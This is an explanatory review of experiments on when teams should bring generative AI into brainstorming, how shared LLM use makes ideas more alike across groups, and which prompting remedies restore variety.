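The Microsoft researchers propose that when team members use separate assistants, the tools share context and the team stop at set points to judge the AI's output together. Every team in their study asked for something similar, which was to work through the stages in sequence instead of in parallel. None asked for a stronger model.

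However, working together on the AI's input doesn't always improve the result. *We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* cites a field experiment with 388 employees at the clothing retailer Gap, in which some pairs talked a problem through and then had Copilot write a draft from the transcript. Their documents scored about five points lower on a 22-point scale than the comparison group's. The procedure may not explain the whole gap, because more people dropped out of some conditions than others and the scoring favoured longer documents. Still, the result is a reason to test shared procedures before recommending them.

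## When in a session should the AI come in?

Starting without the AI seems to protect people's own ideas, but a group can also wait too long to bring it in. *Too Late to Prune*, which has the best evidence on timing, argues that the time elapsed matters less than whether the group has already screened its ideas, meaning compared them and kept a few. The AI's ideas have to compete with the others if they arrive before this screening, but they may go straight into the finished work if they arrive after it.

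### Five schedules for the same assistant

In February and March 2026, the researchers put 444 students at a large public university in China into 148 teams of three. Each team had 40 minutes to invent products or services that combined two everyday things, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. Teams spent the first 15 minutes collecting as many ideas as they could, the next 15 choosing the best and developing them into proposals, and the last 10 checking their work. Members sat at separate workstations and could talk only by text chat.

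The assistant ran on V3.2, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It answered only the member who asked, so the others saw the answer only if that member shared it in the chat. The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of five schedules:

- **Early:** the assistant was available only while the team collected ideas.
- **Early with a warning:** the same, but every answer ended with a reminder that it was only a starting point.
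- **Late:** the assistant was available only while the team chose and developed its ideas.
- **Whole session:** the assistant was available throughout.
- **Never:** the team worked without AI.

Early and late teams each had the assistant for 15 minutes and used it about equally, making 14.9 and 13.8 requests per team.

Two industry experts and two doctoral researchers rated every proposal on scales from 1 to 7, without knowing which team had written it. Originality made up 70% of the creativity score. The rest depended on how well the proposal suited its purpose and how fully the team had worked it out. A team's score was the average across its proposals. In the table, bold marks scores significantly higher than those of teams without AI.

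| When the team had AI | Creativity score | Ideas written down by the screen | The team's own ideas among them | Proposals submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | **4.88** | 19.8 | 1.3 | 2.9 |
| Early with a warning | 4.71 | 13.6 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| Late | 4.52 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Whole session | **4.87** | 12.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| Never | 4.39 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 2.1 |

Teams with early access to AI scored 0.36 points higher than teams with late access (*g* = 0.62) and 0.49 points higher than teams without AI (*g* = 0.83). Late-access teams scored only 0.13 points higher than teams without AI, a difference that could easily be chance. The true effect could be anything from a loss of about 0.2 points to a gain of about 0.45.

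Teams that had the assistant for the whole session did no better or worse than teams that had it only early on. Having AI while choosing ideas therefore did no visible harm to teams that had already used it to collect them.

### Twenty ideas instead of four

The researchers used notes from members' personal drafts to count the distinct ideas each team had before screening. Teams that used AI early had about 20, and teams without AI had about 4. Each team then cut its list to two or three proposals.

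The assistant supplied nearly all of the extra ideas, while the students' own ideas fell from 3.9 per team to 1.3. Kamada and colleagues saw a similar fall in their chat groups. Part of the fall may come from how the researchers counted. Their software credited an idea to the assistant if any sentence in it closely matched one of the assistant's answers. If Tom thought of a shoe that vibrates at street corners and the assistant then suggested it too, the idea would count as the assistant's. People also may not bother to write down their own ideas when they have a ready-made list.

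The chat shows no sign that the extra ideas led to more discussion. Teams that had the AI early entered about 1,600 characters there while collecting ideas, compared with 600 for teams without AI. But they didn't send more messages than those teams over the whole session, so they were probably pasting in the assistant's text.

### A formula for the cost of arriving late

To explain why early teams did better, the researchers built a mathematical model. Like Terwiesch and colleagues, they treat the quality of each idea as a random draw. They also assume that the assistant's ideas and people's ideas are equally good on average.

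Suppose a team has *n* ideas of its own and the assistant can add *a* more. When the team screens ideas, it keeps the *k* best. *M*(*n*) is the average quality of the *k* best out of *n* ideas, and *μ* is the average quality of all ideas. A team that brings in the assistant late also keeps *r* of the assistant's ideas without comparing them with anything.

Proposals improve as the team works on them, though each extra minute helps less than the one before. The function *h* turns minutes into quality. The team has *B* minutes to divide equally among its proposals, and a late assistant's help is worth another *β* minutes. The gap between early and late teams then has three parts:

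| Part of the gap | Formula | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from a larger pool | *M*(*n* + *a*) − *M*(*n*) | Early teams pick their best ideas from a longer list |
| Dilution of quality | *r*/(*k* + *r*) × (*M*(*n*) − *μ*) | Late ideas that nobody compared pull down the average |
| Dilution of development time | *h*(*B*/*k*) − *h*((*B* + *β*)/(*k* + *r*)) | Late teams spread their time over more proposals |

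If proposal quality follows a bell curve, the two best of 20 random draws average about 1.64 standard deviations above the mean and the two best of 4 average about 0.66, a difference of 0.98. The researchers estimate that the standard deviation of proposal quality is about 0.47 points, after allowing for noise in the raters' marks. A pool of 20 instead of 4 should therefore raise the score by about 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 by which early teams beat teams without AI.

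A late team dilutes the quality of its proposals when it adds ideas from the assistant that are weaker than its own. Suppose the team keeps its two best ideas out of four, which average 0.66 standard deviations above the mean, and adds two average ideas from the assistant. The four proposals then average 0.33 standard deviations above the mean, a loss of about 0.16 points.

The team also has to split its 15 minutes among four proposals instead of two, which leaves less than four minutes for each. The assistant would have to do another 15 minutes' worth of work to make up for that.

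The model also explains why a team late in a session would keep ideas without comparing them. Comparing takes time away from developing ideas, and time is scarcest near the deadline. In the paper's numerical example, a team stops to compare a new idea only if at least about half of the selection stage remains.

### How well does the formula fit?

The close match between 0.46 and 0.49 depends on assuming that every team kept two ideas, but early teams submitted nearly three proposals. If they kept their three best out of 20, the predicted gain falls to about 0.38.

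The calculation also assumes that teams recognise their best ideas, which people with AI at Procter & Gamble often failed to do. It treats the 20 ideas as independent too, although Terwiesch and colleagues found that an LLM's ideas resemble each other more than people's do. The assistant's ideas may have been even more alike because its "temperature", which controls how random an LLM's output is, was 0.1, compared with 0.7 in Terwiesch and colleagues' study. But the gain would be larger if the assistant's ideas were better than the students', as GPT-4's were in that study. The calculation shows only that a larger pool could account for the benefit of early access.

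The data give less support to the other two parts of the formula. Proposals that teams began before the screen scored about the same as those they began afterwards, though the earlier ones should have scored higher if unscreened ideas diluted quality. Late teams' proposals didn't seem underdeveloped either. They were about as long as those of teams without AI, and raters found them slightly more detailed, though that difference could be due to chance. Late teams mainly lost the chance to choose from a long list.

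### What late teams did with the assistant

Teams given AI late reached the screen with about four ideas, as did teams without AI, but then dropped most of them. Only 11% of these ideas reappeared in their submissions, compared with 32% for teams without AI, and 5% of the text they submitted resembled anything they had written or discussed before the screen.

Many late teams looked for more ideas instead of developing the ones they had. They asked for new ideas in 29% of their requests, compared with 11% for whole-session teams, which had an assistant with the same instructions during the same 15 minutes. Some of the late teams' requests came from getting started, since students often pasted in the whole task, but even without each team's first three requests, the figures were 21% and 9%. Teams were randomly assigned to use the assistant earlier or not, so earlier use very probably caused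 the difference. A team with few ideas has more to gain from another one than a team that has just sorted through a dozen.

Making a group wait for the AI isn't enough to keep the group's own ideas in the finished work. About 82% of the sentences that late teams submitted closely matched the assistant's text, compared with 65% for early teams and 93% for whole-session teams. A match doesn't prove that the idea came from the AI, because a student may have had the idea and asked the assistant to write it up.

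Teams that got the assistant late were also more likely to submit its ideas without discussing them. About 10% of the ideas it gave these teams ended up in the submission without ever appearing in the chat, compared with 4% for teams that got it early. At the library, Lena might ask an LLM for one more idea five minutes before the deadline and paste its paragraph on a homework club into the proposal without telling Tom.

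This doesn't seem to explain the late teams' lower scores, though. Whole-session teams did it even more, with 11% of the assistant's ideas in the selection stage and 29% in the final review, and their proposals scored as high as the early teams'. Unshared text may be a bigger problem for a team that has to carry out its proposal than for students who only have to hand one in.

### Warning people not to rely on the AI

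In one group of early teams, every answer from the assistant came with a notice in bold italics that the AI was "only an initial reference point" and that members should discuss its ideas. The notice reduced the share of submitted sentences that closely matched the assistant's text from 65% to 47%.

Creativity scores fell by 0.17 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers conclude that the warning reduced reliance without changing quality. But the true change could be anything from a gain of 0.15 to a loss of 0.49, and a loss that large would cancel the whole benefit of early access. Warned teams scored higher than teams without AI, but that difference was not statistically significant either.

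The warning also didn't encourage people to think of more ideas themselves. Warned and unwarned teams both wrote down 1.3 ideas of their own, but warned teams had about 12 ideas from the assistant instead of 19, so they seem to have trusted the AI less. A group that wants more ideas from its members probably needs to set aside time for people to think on their own.

### Counting proposals, and letting AI judge them

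The main score does not account for how many proposals a team submitted. If each proposal earns a bonus of 0.1 points, late teams' lead over teams without AI grows from 0.13 to a statistically significant 0.28 points. Late teams match early teams only when the bonus reaches 0.46 points per proposal.

The students had some reason to care about quantity, because the researchers had told them beforehand that experts would judge mainly creativity and feasibility but also, to a lesser extent, the number of proposals. Late teams that padded their submissions were partly responding to these criteria. Without that instruction, they might have submitted fewer proposals, and the gap between early and late access might have been smaller.

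Late access also has a benefit that the average doesn't show. The best proposals from teams given AI late scored 0.43 points higher than the best from teams without AI. For teams given AI early, the difference was 0.65 points. Part of the late teams' gain comes from submitting more proposals, but an organisation that needs only one would still benefit if it could pick the best.

The researchers also had ten LLMs from five companies score the proposals with the same instructions. The table shows how many standard deviations each type of team scored above teams without AI.

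| Lead over teams without AI | Human raters | LLM raters |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Late | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| Whole session | 0.77 | 1.41 |

The LLMs' scores reflected the benefit of AI but not the effect of its timing. One reason is that people's scores fell more as teams submitted more proposals, by 0.18 points per extra proposal compared with 0.06 for the LLMs. This explains only about a sixth of the disagreement between people and LLMs over early and late access. LLMs may also favour text written by AI, but leaving out the two DeepSeek models, which are the most closely related to the AI assistant, made no difference.

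The LLM raters agreed with each other much more than the human raters did, but raters who agree can all miss the same thing. The researchers prefer the human ratings because they wanted to know what experts would think. That is reasonable, and it means a company that uses AI both to suggest ideas and to judge them might never notice that its teams are getting the suggestions too late.

### How far can we trust the timing result?

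This is one of the stronger experiments on groups and AI because the researchers assigned teams at random, published their plan in advance and, unlike Govers et al. and La Scala et al., compared whole teams.

The evidence is still not overwhelming. A gap as large as the one between early and late teams would arise by chance about 2% of the time. But the researchers made eight comparisons between schedules, and the correction they had planned for this raises the figure to 4.8%, just under the usual 5% threshold. Two stricter corrections raise it to 8.6% and 10.7%.

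The raters often disagreed. The reliability of their combined score was 0.44, where 1 would mean perfect agreement, and average scores ranged from 3.05 for the strictest rater to 5.36 for the most generous. Differences in strictness don't bias the comparison, because every rater marked every team. All four rated early teams above late teams, but they differed on how early teams compared with teams without AI. The two industry experts rated early teams 0.78 points higher, while the two doctoral researchers rated them only 0.20 higher, which could be chance.

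The results also varied between tasks. Early teams beat late teams by 0.64 points when combining a refrigerator with a calendar and by 0.17 when combining a backpack with a pet accessory. Each task had only about ten teams per schedule, so this variation may mean little.

Early and late teams differed in the assistant's instructions as well as its timing. The researchers told it to supply as many ideas as possible in the first stage and to help refine and choose ideas in the second.

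A more basic problem is that every team reached the screen after 15 minutes, so we can't tell whether late access failed because it came after the screen or because it came late in the session. To find out, researchers would have to vary the timing of the screen and the AI separately. The participants were all students at one university doing one kind of short task with one model, so we also don't know how the result would change for an experienced team with a week to work.

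### Writers who had their own ideas first

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, seem to recommend the opposite. They asked 60 people online to think of arguments for a health claim, for example that urine doesn't soothe a jellyfish sting. Everyone worked alone. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write at least three ideas of their own first.

| Average | GPT-4 from the start | Own ideas first |
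|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to GPT-4's ideas | **0.90** | 0.65 |
| Feeling of being in control (1–7) | 3.4 | **4.4** |
| Feeling that the work was theirs (1–7) | 4.0 | **5.0** |
| Confidence in their creativity (1–7) | 4.6 | **5.3** |

Bold marks the higher figure where the difference was statistically significant. The difference in the number of ideas was just short of significance (*p* = 0.063), and the variety of each person's ideas didn't differ significantly.

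People who started with GPT-4 also lost confidence in their own creativity during the session, while those who started alone did not. One participant who had GPT-4 from the start wrote that its speed "devalues the time that goes into my own thought process". Qin and colleagues conclude that designers should delay access to AI until people have had some ideas of their own.

The similarity result is weaker evidence of fixation than it seems. People who had to write three ideas before seeing GPT-4's could not copy from it in those three, so the procedure alone would make their lists less similar. The measure also tends to rise with the number of AI ideas a person has seen, so people who had GPT-4 from the start would score higher if they requested more ideas, even if they copied no more closely.

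The effects on people's feelings are more convincing, although they don't show who had the better ideas. Nobody rated the quality of the arguments.

### Do the two experiments agree?

*Too Late to Prune* argues that its result doesn't conflict with Qin and colleagues'. According to the paper, both groups of writers in Qin and colleagues' study got GPT-4 before any selection, so the difference between them shows the effect of fixation, whereas the paper's own experiment shows the effect of the screen.

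That is possible, but the evidence doesn't establish it. The writers never had to choose among their ideas, so their experiment had no screening step that the AI could come before. We could equally say that people who saved three finished ideas and then consulted GPT-4 were in a similar position to the late teams. The results are compatible mainly because the researchers measured different things. Qin and colleagues measured how many ideas people had, how closely these resembled the AI's and how people felt, while the other researchers measured how experts rated finished proposals.

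In both experiments, people relied on AI for ideas when it was available from the start. Teams with early access wrote down fewer ideas of their own, and writers with immediate access submitted ideas closer to GPT-4's. This reliance made the writers feel less responsible for the result, but the teams still got higher marks. When a group should bring in AI therefore depends partly on whether it wants the best proposal or wants its members to do the thinking.

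A group might get both a long list and plenty of its own ideas by working without the AI first, then consulting it before the screen. For example, a team could spend seven minutes writing its own ideas and the next eight asking the AI for more. Neither experiment tested this with teams. The early teams all had the assistant from the first minute, and the late teams got it only when it was time to choose. This order also fits what Govers and colleagues observed, since their teams mostly turned to AI when they ran out of ideas.

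Having an idea before using AI doesn't guarantee that it will stay distinct, however. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people wrote an idea alone and then refined it with an AI. Their ideas became more alike when the AI led the work or made suggestions, and less alike when it asked them questions. Once people have their own ideas, what they ask the AI to do may matter as much as when they ask.

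*The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* (2025) also compares stages of work, in graphic design. In a laboratory experiment, AI made the work of both design students and novices more creative in the ideas stage. When they turned an idea into a finished design, AI still helped the novices, but the design students took 57% longer with it and did no better than those without it. A field experiment with professional designers also found that AI helped in the ideas stage and slowed the designers down afterwards.

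This supports using AI early, but doesn't show that the screen is the reason. In video recordings, the more skilled designers repeatedly revised and redid their work, apparently because the AI's approach clashed with their own. Less experienced people may gain more from late help than experts do.

### More time can change the answer

One large experiment suggests that the length of the session matters too. Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026), in *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, asked 393 people in the United States to act as city councillors. They had to write an essay on whether to accept a settlement from a company that had polluted the town's water, using seven documents of varying reliability. Some had a GPT-4o chatbot for the first third of the time, the last third or all of it, and others had none. Half had 10 minutes and half had 30. Essays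 earned points for valid arguments and for citing and judging the documents, and lost points for errors.

| Average essay score | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot in the first third | 3.80 | 4.51 |
| Chatbot throughout | 3.49 | 4.71 |
| Chatbot in the last third | 1.86 | 5.77 |
| No chatbot | 2.75 | 5.76 |

With 10 minutes, people who had the chatbot from the start did best. With 30 minutes, they did worse than people who began alone, though the individual differences weren't significant. The change in pattern between 10 and 30 minutes was significant. People who started alone used the extra time to find more arguments that the chatbot hadn't given them, while people who started with it hardly did.

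With 30 minutes, people who got the chatbot at the end wrote as many arguments as people who never had it, but their essays were less one-sided, a benefit the total score doesn't measure. Several had argued only against the settlement, then added points in its favour after consulting the chatbot.

Weighing documents alone is quite different from inventing products in a team. An LLM also marked the essays, though Zhi and colleagues checked a sample of 100 by hand. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that "before the screen" applies to sessions of any length. The student teams had only 15 minutes to collect ideas. With an hour, the teams without AI might have come up with many more ideas by themselves, and early access might have helped less.

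If the librarians have an hour, they could write ideas separately first, turn to an LLM once they slow down, and put its suggestions on the same board as everyone else's before they choose. They could then use it to find weaknesses in the ideas they have kept. If the LLM suggests a new idea at that point, they should compare it with their existing choices before adding it. The mathematical model predicts that this check would recover some of the value of a late idea, but nobody has tested this with real teams.

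## Do ideas become more alike when many people use the same AI?

If many teams use the same LLM, each team's list of ideas may improve while the lists become more alike. A team sees only its own list, so it can't tell whether other teams are getting the same suggestions.

### Five libraries and one LLM

Suppose five libraries in one county each have a team like Rosa, Tom, Imran and Lena's, and each team lists ten ideas for attracting teenagers. Without AI, all five teams think of a gaming evening and a film evening, and the other eight ideas on each list appear on no other list. When they all use the same LLM, every team copies the same six suggestions, such as paying teenagers to teach phone skills, and adds four ideas of its own.

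| Invented figures | Without AI | With the same LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Different ideas on each team's list | 10 | 10 |
| Average rating of an idea (1–5) | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Different ideas on all five lists together | 42 | 26 |

Each team would conclude that the LLM had helped, because the team's ideas are better on average and no less varied. Only someone who read all five lists would notice that the teams' ideas had become more alike.

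Anderson, Shah and Kreminski (2024), in *Homogenization Effects of Large Language Models on Human Creative Ideation*, compared ChatGPT with Oblique Strategies, a deck of cards with hints for people who are stuck. Each ChatGPT user's ideas were about as varied as each card user's, but the ChatGPT users' pooled ideas were more alike. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, ran an online experiment in which some writers could get short story ideas from an LLM. These writers' stories were rated more creative than those of writers without AI, but they were also more alike.

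### Measuring how alike ideas are

Most of these studies use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Cosine similarity treats two lists as arrows and compares their directions. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way and close to 0 when the texts have little in common.

Among the student products Terwiesch and colleagues studied, an adjustable book holder and a laptop riser have similar embeddings because both are stands that make reading more comfortable. The embedding of a strap that fixes a water bottle to a backpack is far from both. The diversity score for a set of ideas is 1 minus the average similarity of every pair, so sets of more similar ideas score lower.

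Embedding similarity also depends on wording. Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026), in *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, found that two people's suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37 because the people phrased them differently. An LLM's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope scored 0.71, largely because both descriptions mentioned sensors, tracking and an app.

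Deng and colleagues therefore had an LLM label each fitness product by the type of fitness, the psychological need it met and the form it took, and counted how many of the 810 possible combinations each set of ideas covered. People's ideas were still more diverse than the LLM's, but embeddings made the gap look two to three times as large. Terwiesch and colleagues tested how much of the gap in their own study came from wording by having an LLM rewrite all the ideas, people's and AI's, and 80–90% of the gap remained. The two studies differ on how much wording matters, but in both the LLM's ideas were less diverse.

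### Nine Build-a-Breeze Castles

The best-known evidence comes from *ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, *Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), which reanalyses experiments by Lee and Chung. In those experiments, people did creative tasks with ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), with web search or with no tool, and those with ChatGPT produced more creative answers. Prochazka, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reproduced the results from the original data in *A comment on "An Empirical Investigation of the Impact of ChatGPT"* and reported effect sizes from 0.32 to 1.88.

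Meincke and his colleagues compared the answers with each other instead of scoring them one by one. In one task, people invented a toy using a brick and a fan. The Mack Institute's *New in Nature* reports that 94% of the ideas from ChatGPT users shared concepts with other ideas, whereas every idea from people without AI was unique. Nine people independently named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". Across five experiments, ChatGPT users' ideas were significantly less diverse in 37 of 45 comparisons.

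The 94% needs careful interpretation because overlaps become more likely as more people take part. Axios' *Study* (2025) also reports the number of unique concepts, counting overlapping ideas as one. People who combined their own ideas with web searches produced the most unique concepts. The 45 comparisons reuse data from five experiments, so they are not 45 separate confirmations.

One of the five experiments showed no clear drop in variety, perhaps because the task left little room for variety even without AI, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. Participants also often sent ChatGPT similar prompts, so some of the sameness may come from how they used it. Lee and Chung designed their tasks, such as finding a gift, to measure individual creativity, and nobody worked in a group. The reanalysis also can't show whether people's ideas stay alike once they stop using the AI.

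### Better products, but fewer kinds

Terwiesch and colleagues' comparison of product ideas from GPT-4 and design students is closer to what companies do. It used 200 ideas from each, and the students had written theirs in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Based on potential customers' answers, the estimated average chance of buying was 40% for the students' products and 46–49% for GPT-4's. GPT-4 produced 35 of the 40 most wanted ideas and the students produced 5, hence the figure of "seven times as likely".

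But GPT-4's ideas were much more alike than the students', with an average similarity of 0.41–0.43 compared with 0.22. Terwiesch and colleagues reanalysed data from three other studies and found a gap in the same direction, with effect sizes from 0.38 to more than 5.

The ideas that GPT-4 missed were mostly unusual products that few people said they would buy. The further a student's idea was from anything GPT-4 had suggested, the less customers wanted to buy it. People and GPT-4 produced the same number of ideas that were above the median for both novelty and appeal. But customers may underrate a product that is unlike anything they know, so purchase ratings are a weak test of the most original ideas.

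### Why separate conversations give the same answers

When GPT-4o wrote many ideas in one conversation, its diversity score in the student-product task was 0.68, compared with 0.77 for the students. When Terwiesch and colleagues opened a new conversation for every idea, the score fell to 0.45. Within a conversation, an LLM can use its earlier suggestions to avoid repeating itself. Each new conversation starts from the same point, without those suggestions, as happens when many teams consult the LLM separately.

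Deng and colleagues compared 99 people with 99 separate GPT-4o sessions, each producing ten ideas for fitness products, one at a time. Together, the people covered 208 combinations and the sessions covered 89. Yet the ideas from a single session were as varied as those from a single person, with each new idea adding about one new category to the list.

The difference was in their first ideas, which covered an average of 14.3 of the 28 categories for ten people and 8.7 for ten GPT-4o sessions. Deng and colleagues attribute this to what they call knowledge partitioning. Each person knows a small, distinctive part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher might suggest a hiking app that follows migrating birds. An LLM blends many people's text, and later training on people's preferences pushes it towards answers most people like.

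Newer models don't reliably solve the problem. Terwiesch and colleagues found that most models from 2024 and early 2025 produced more varied ideas than the GPT-4 of 2023, though OpenAI's o3-mini did worse and repeatedly suggested desk organisers. But when Deng and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a much later model, the first ideas from ten sessions covered only 4.2 categories. The minimum is 3, which would mean that all ten ideas were of the same kind.

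### What happened in networks of people and AI

These studies pool ideas from people or sessions that had no contact with each other. In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks*, Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) instead let ideas pass from one participant to the next. They recruited 879 people in the UK and built networks of 25 places on a five-by-five grid, filled by people, GPT-4o or both. In each of 25 rounds, the person or AI in each place chose a story from a neighbouring place, rewrote it creatively and passed it on. Each person took part once and didn't know whether a person or an AI had written the story. Every network began with the same short story about John, who can't find his door key because his cat is playing with it indoors.

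| | People only | GPT-4o only | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity, as other people rated it (1–5) | 2.48 | 3.57 | 2.33 |
| Change in creativity from first to last rounds | −0.13 | +0.46 | +0.26 |
| Diversity, averaged over all rounds (0–1) | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |

The AI-only network started with the most diverse stories, but its diversity fell by 0.03 as the stories drifted towards space and dreams. The mixed network started about as diverse as the human one, but its diversity rose by 0.10 and it finished as the most diverse of the three. Shiiku and colleagues think people provided continuity by keeping John and his keys in the stories, while GPT-4o added new material.

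The mixed network's stories were no more creative than people's, though, and far less creative than the AI's. The study also measured diversity by how few words the stories shared, which is crude when every story descends from the same one. People kept the original vocabulary, so their stories count as similar on this measure, and part of the mixed network's rise in diversity may reflect GPT-4o replacing those words. There seems to have been only one network of each kind, since 25 places over 25 rounds make 625 contributions, exactly the number in the human-only condition. We therefore can't tell how much of the difference was luck.

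*Collective creativity in hybrid societies*, a review from September 2026, uses this experiment to argue that AI need not narrow a group's ideas. It criticises researchers for drawing conclusions about populations from people who worked alone. According to the review, people and LLMs search differently, so the effect on a group's ideas depends on how many of each it has and how they are connected.

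The hidden-word relays from Li and colleagues also support this. People in mixed relays guessed a larger share of different words than people in relays without AI, and Gemini guessed a larger share than it did among copies of itself. The argument is plausible, but these two experiments share two researchers, and neither involved a group talking through a problem. In Lai and colleagues' more conversational task, human pairs had more varied ideas than pairs of one person and GPT-4o. Mixed groups can therefore avoid narrowing, but adding an AI to a group doesn't ensure it.

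### Letting people have the ideas

One remedy is to have people supply the ideas and leave the rest to the AI. Dong and Yakura (2026) tested this in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* with 644 online writers, about half of them native English speakers. The writers invented metaphors for experiences such as sitting through a boring class and briefly explained each one. Some worked without AI, some got five complete suggestions from GPT-4o, and some wrote their own metaphor before GPT-4o suggested explanations for it.

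The metaphors were more alike when GPT-4o had suggested them. When people wrote their own and used GPT-4o only for the explanation, the metaphors were about as varied as those of people without AI. This is partly a result of the design, because GPT-4o had no part in writing those metaphors. When Dong and Yakura compared the metaphors and explanations together, the texts of both AI groups were more alike than those of people without AI.

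A test with short stories is more demanding, because the AI could have undone what people contributed. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) passed each story through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. They had a person do one stage and AI do the rest, and varied which stage the person did. When a person wrote the plan, the stories were more varied even after all the later AI stages, and no less creative. When a person did the revising, the stories were also more varied but less creative. Each arrangement had only 22 to 24 complete chains, so the ranking of the stages is less certain than the general benefit of a human plan.

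People can also go first by choosing the problem for the AI to solve. Terwiesch and colleagues took 100 student ideas and asked GPT-4o for a different solution to the problem each one addressed. The table compares this remedy with their others, using sets of 100 ideas.

| Who produced the ideas | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.773 |
| Four LLMs, with 25 ideas from each | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o playing random characters | 0.757 |
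| GPT-4o solving problems that students picked | 0.739 |
| GPT-4o with step-by-step prompting | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o with a plain request | 0.679 |
| GPT-4o told twice to make each idea bolder | 0.575 |

### Prompting for variety

In step-by-step prompting, which researchers call chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks for a set of short idea titles, then tells the LLM to make them bolder and more different from each other, and then asks for full descriptions. The LLM has less of its own text to imitate when it revises, and it compares the ideas before developing any of them.

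The gain was small in Terwiesch and colleagues' study and larger in Deng and colleagues' second experiment. There, step-by-step prompting raised the number of combinations that GPT-4o covered in 83 sessions from 85 to 152, while 83 people covered 196. Part of the increase came from producing all ten ideas at once, since the full method helped less when the ideas came one by one. The same procedure didn't help people, who covered 184 combinations with it. Telling people to be different doesn't seem to free them from ideas they already have in mind.

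Asking an AI only for bolder ideas can make the ideas more alike. When GPT-4o had to make the same ideas bolder twice, it added scents to many of them. It apparently linked boldness to a fixed set of product features.

Assigning the AI different characters gives separate teams different starting points, while step-by-step prompting only makes each list broader. Deng and colleagues gave each GPT-4o session a random identity, such as a retired politician who had campaigned for library funding, and the 99 sessions covered 208 combinations, the same number as people did. Sessions that used famous fitness entrepreneurs covered only 164, perhaps because LLMs associate them with similar things. In the smaller comparison, ordinary characters combined with step-by-step prompting covered 240 combinations, while people covered 196.

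Dong and Yakura got a different result. They built characters from their writers' real backgrounds and tried three LLMs, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but every simulated set was less diverse than every human one. Their characters consisted mainly of facts such as age, education and first language, which may predict someone's ideas less well than a profession or hobby would. They also relied on embeddings, which tend to exaggerate the gap in diversity. Deng and colleagues measured only variety, so we don't know whether the extra combinations were any good.

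Using several LLMs is the simplest remedy. Ideas pooled from GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini Pro 2.0, DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 were about as diverse as the students' ideas. But pooling added almost nothing over the best single model, GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.756 for diversity. Pooling mainly protects a team from relying on a model with less diverse ideas, since individual models scored from 0.50 to 0.76 and a team can't easily tell where its model falls in that range.

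All these prompting studies examined what LLMs write on their own. None tested whether teams that use characters or several models end up with more varied lists after choosing and rewriting the suggestions.

### When does it matter?

Suppose each of the five libraries tries one idea for a year. Without AI, they try five different ideas, each with a 30% chance of working. With the LLM, they all try its top suggestion, which has a 40% chance of working and will work at either all five libraries or none.

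| Invented figures | Five different ideas | The same idea everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Libraries that succeed, on average | 1.5 | 2 |
| Chance that at least one library succeeds | 83% | 40% |

Each library does better with the LLM, but the county does worse if it hopes to find one idea that works and copy it the next year. A narrower range of ideas causes the same problem whenever many groups search for different answers and can learn from each other, as companies in a market or research teams in a science do. Deng and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 41 million research papers, in which AI tools raised scientists' productivity but reduced the range of topics they studied.

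No single group has much reason to keep ideas from becoming more alike, because the benefit of variety goes mostly to others. The writers in Dong and Yakura's study faced the same conflict. Complete suggestions from GPT-4o raised the ratings of their metaphors on average but made the metaphors more alike. The weakest metaphors improved most, and for non-native speakers the AI made only the weakest ones more novel and surprising.

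A single group that needs one good idea can mostly ignore the problem, because its best idea is what matters, and GPT-4 supplied most of the best ones in the student-product study. If its list looks repetitive, the group can ask the LLM for more ideas. As Terwiesch and colleagues increased the number of GPT-4o's ideas from 100 to 1,000, the ideas came steadily closer to covering everything the students had thought of, although some student ideas remained very different from all of GPT-4o's. Similarity matters more when a group has to stand out from rivals who use the same LLM, since a toy company that launched a Build-a-Breeze Castle, for example, might find eight others on sale.

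The county could get some of both benefits by giving each library a different problem to start from. Rosa's team might ask why teenagers can't get home in the evening, while another team asks why teenagers find the building boring. The teams could then use the same LLM and would probably get different suggestions because they asked different questions.

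## Do people get worse at generating ideas without the AI?

In several experiments, people wrote fewer ideas of their own when an LLM was there to supply them, but they may have been just as able to think of ideas without it. To find out, researchers have to take the AI away and test people again, and few have done this for idea generation.

### Three claims that need different experiments

People who say that AI erodes creativity may mean different things. One is a carry-over effect. After a morning with the LLM, Rosa has fewer ideas of her own that afternoon, or ideas more like the LLM's, perhaps because its suggestions are still on her mind. She may be back to normal the next day.

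Loss of skill is more serious. Suppose Rosa has run good idea sessions for years, then has the LLM run them for a year. Even after a few weeks without it, she can't run them as well as she used to.

People can also fail to develop the skill in the first place. If the library hires a trainee, Amina, who uses the LLM from her first day, she may be worse at finding ideas alone after two years than Rosa was at the same stage.

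| Claim | Who should take part | When to test them without AI | Whom to compare them with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry-over effect | Anyone | Minutes or days after using AI | People who did the same tasks without AI |
| Loss of skill | People who already have the skill | Before they start using AI regularly, and months later | Their own earlier scores, and skilled people who carried on without AI |
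| Skill never learned | Beginners | After a period of training, and again later | Beginners who trained without AI |

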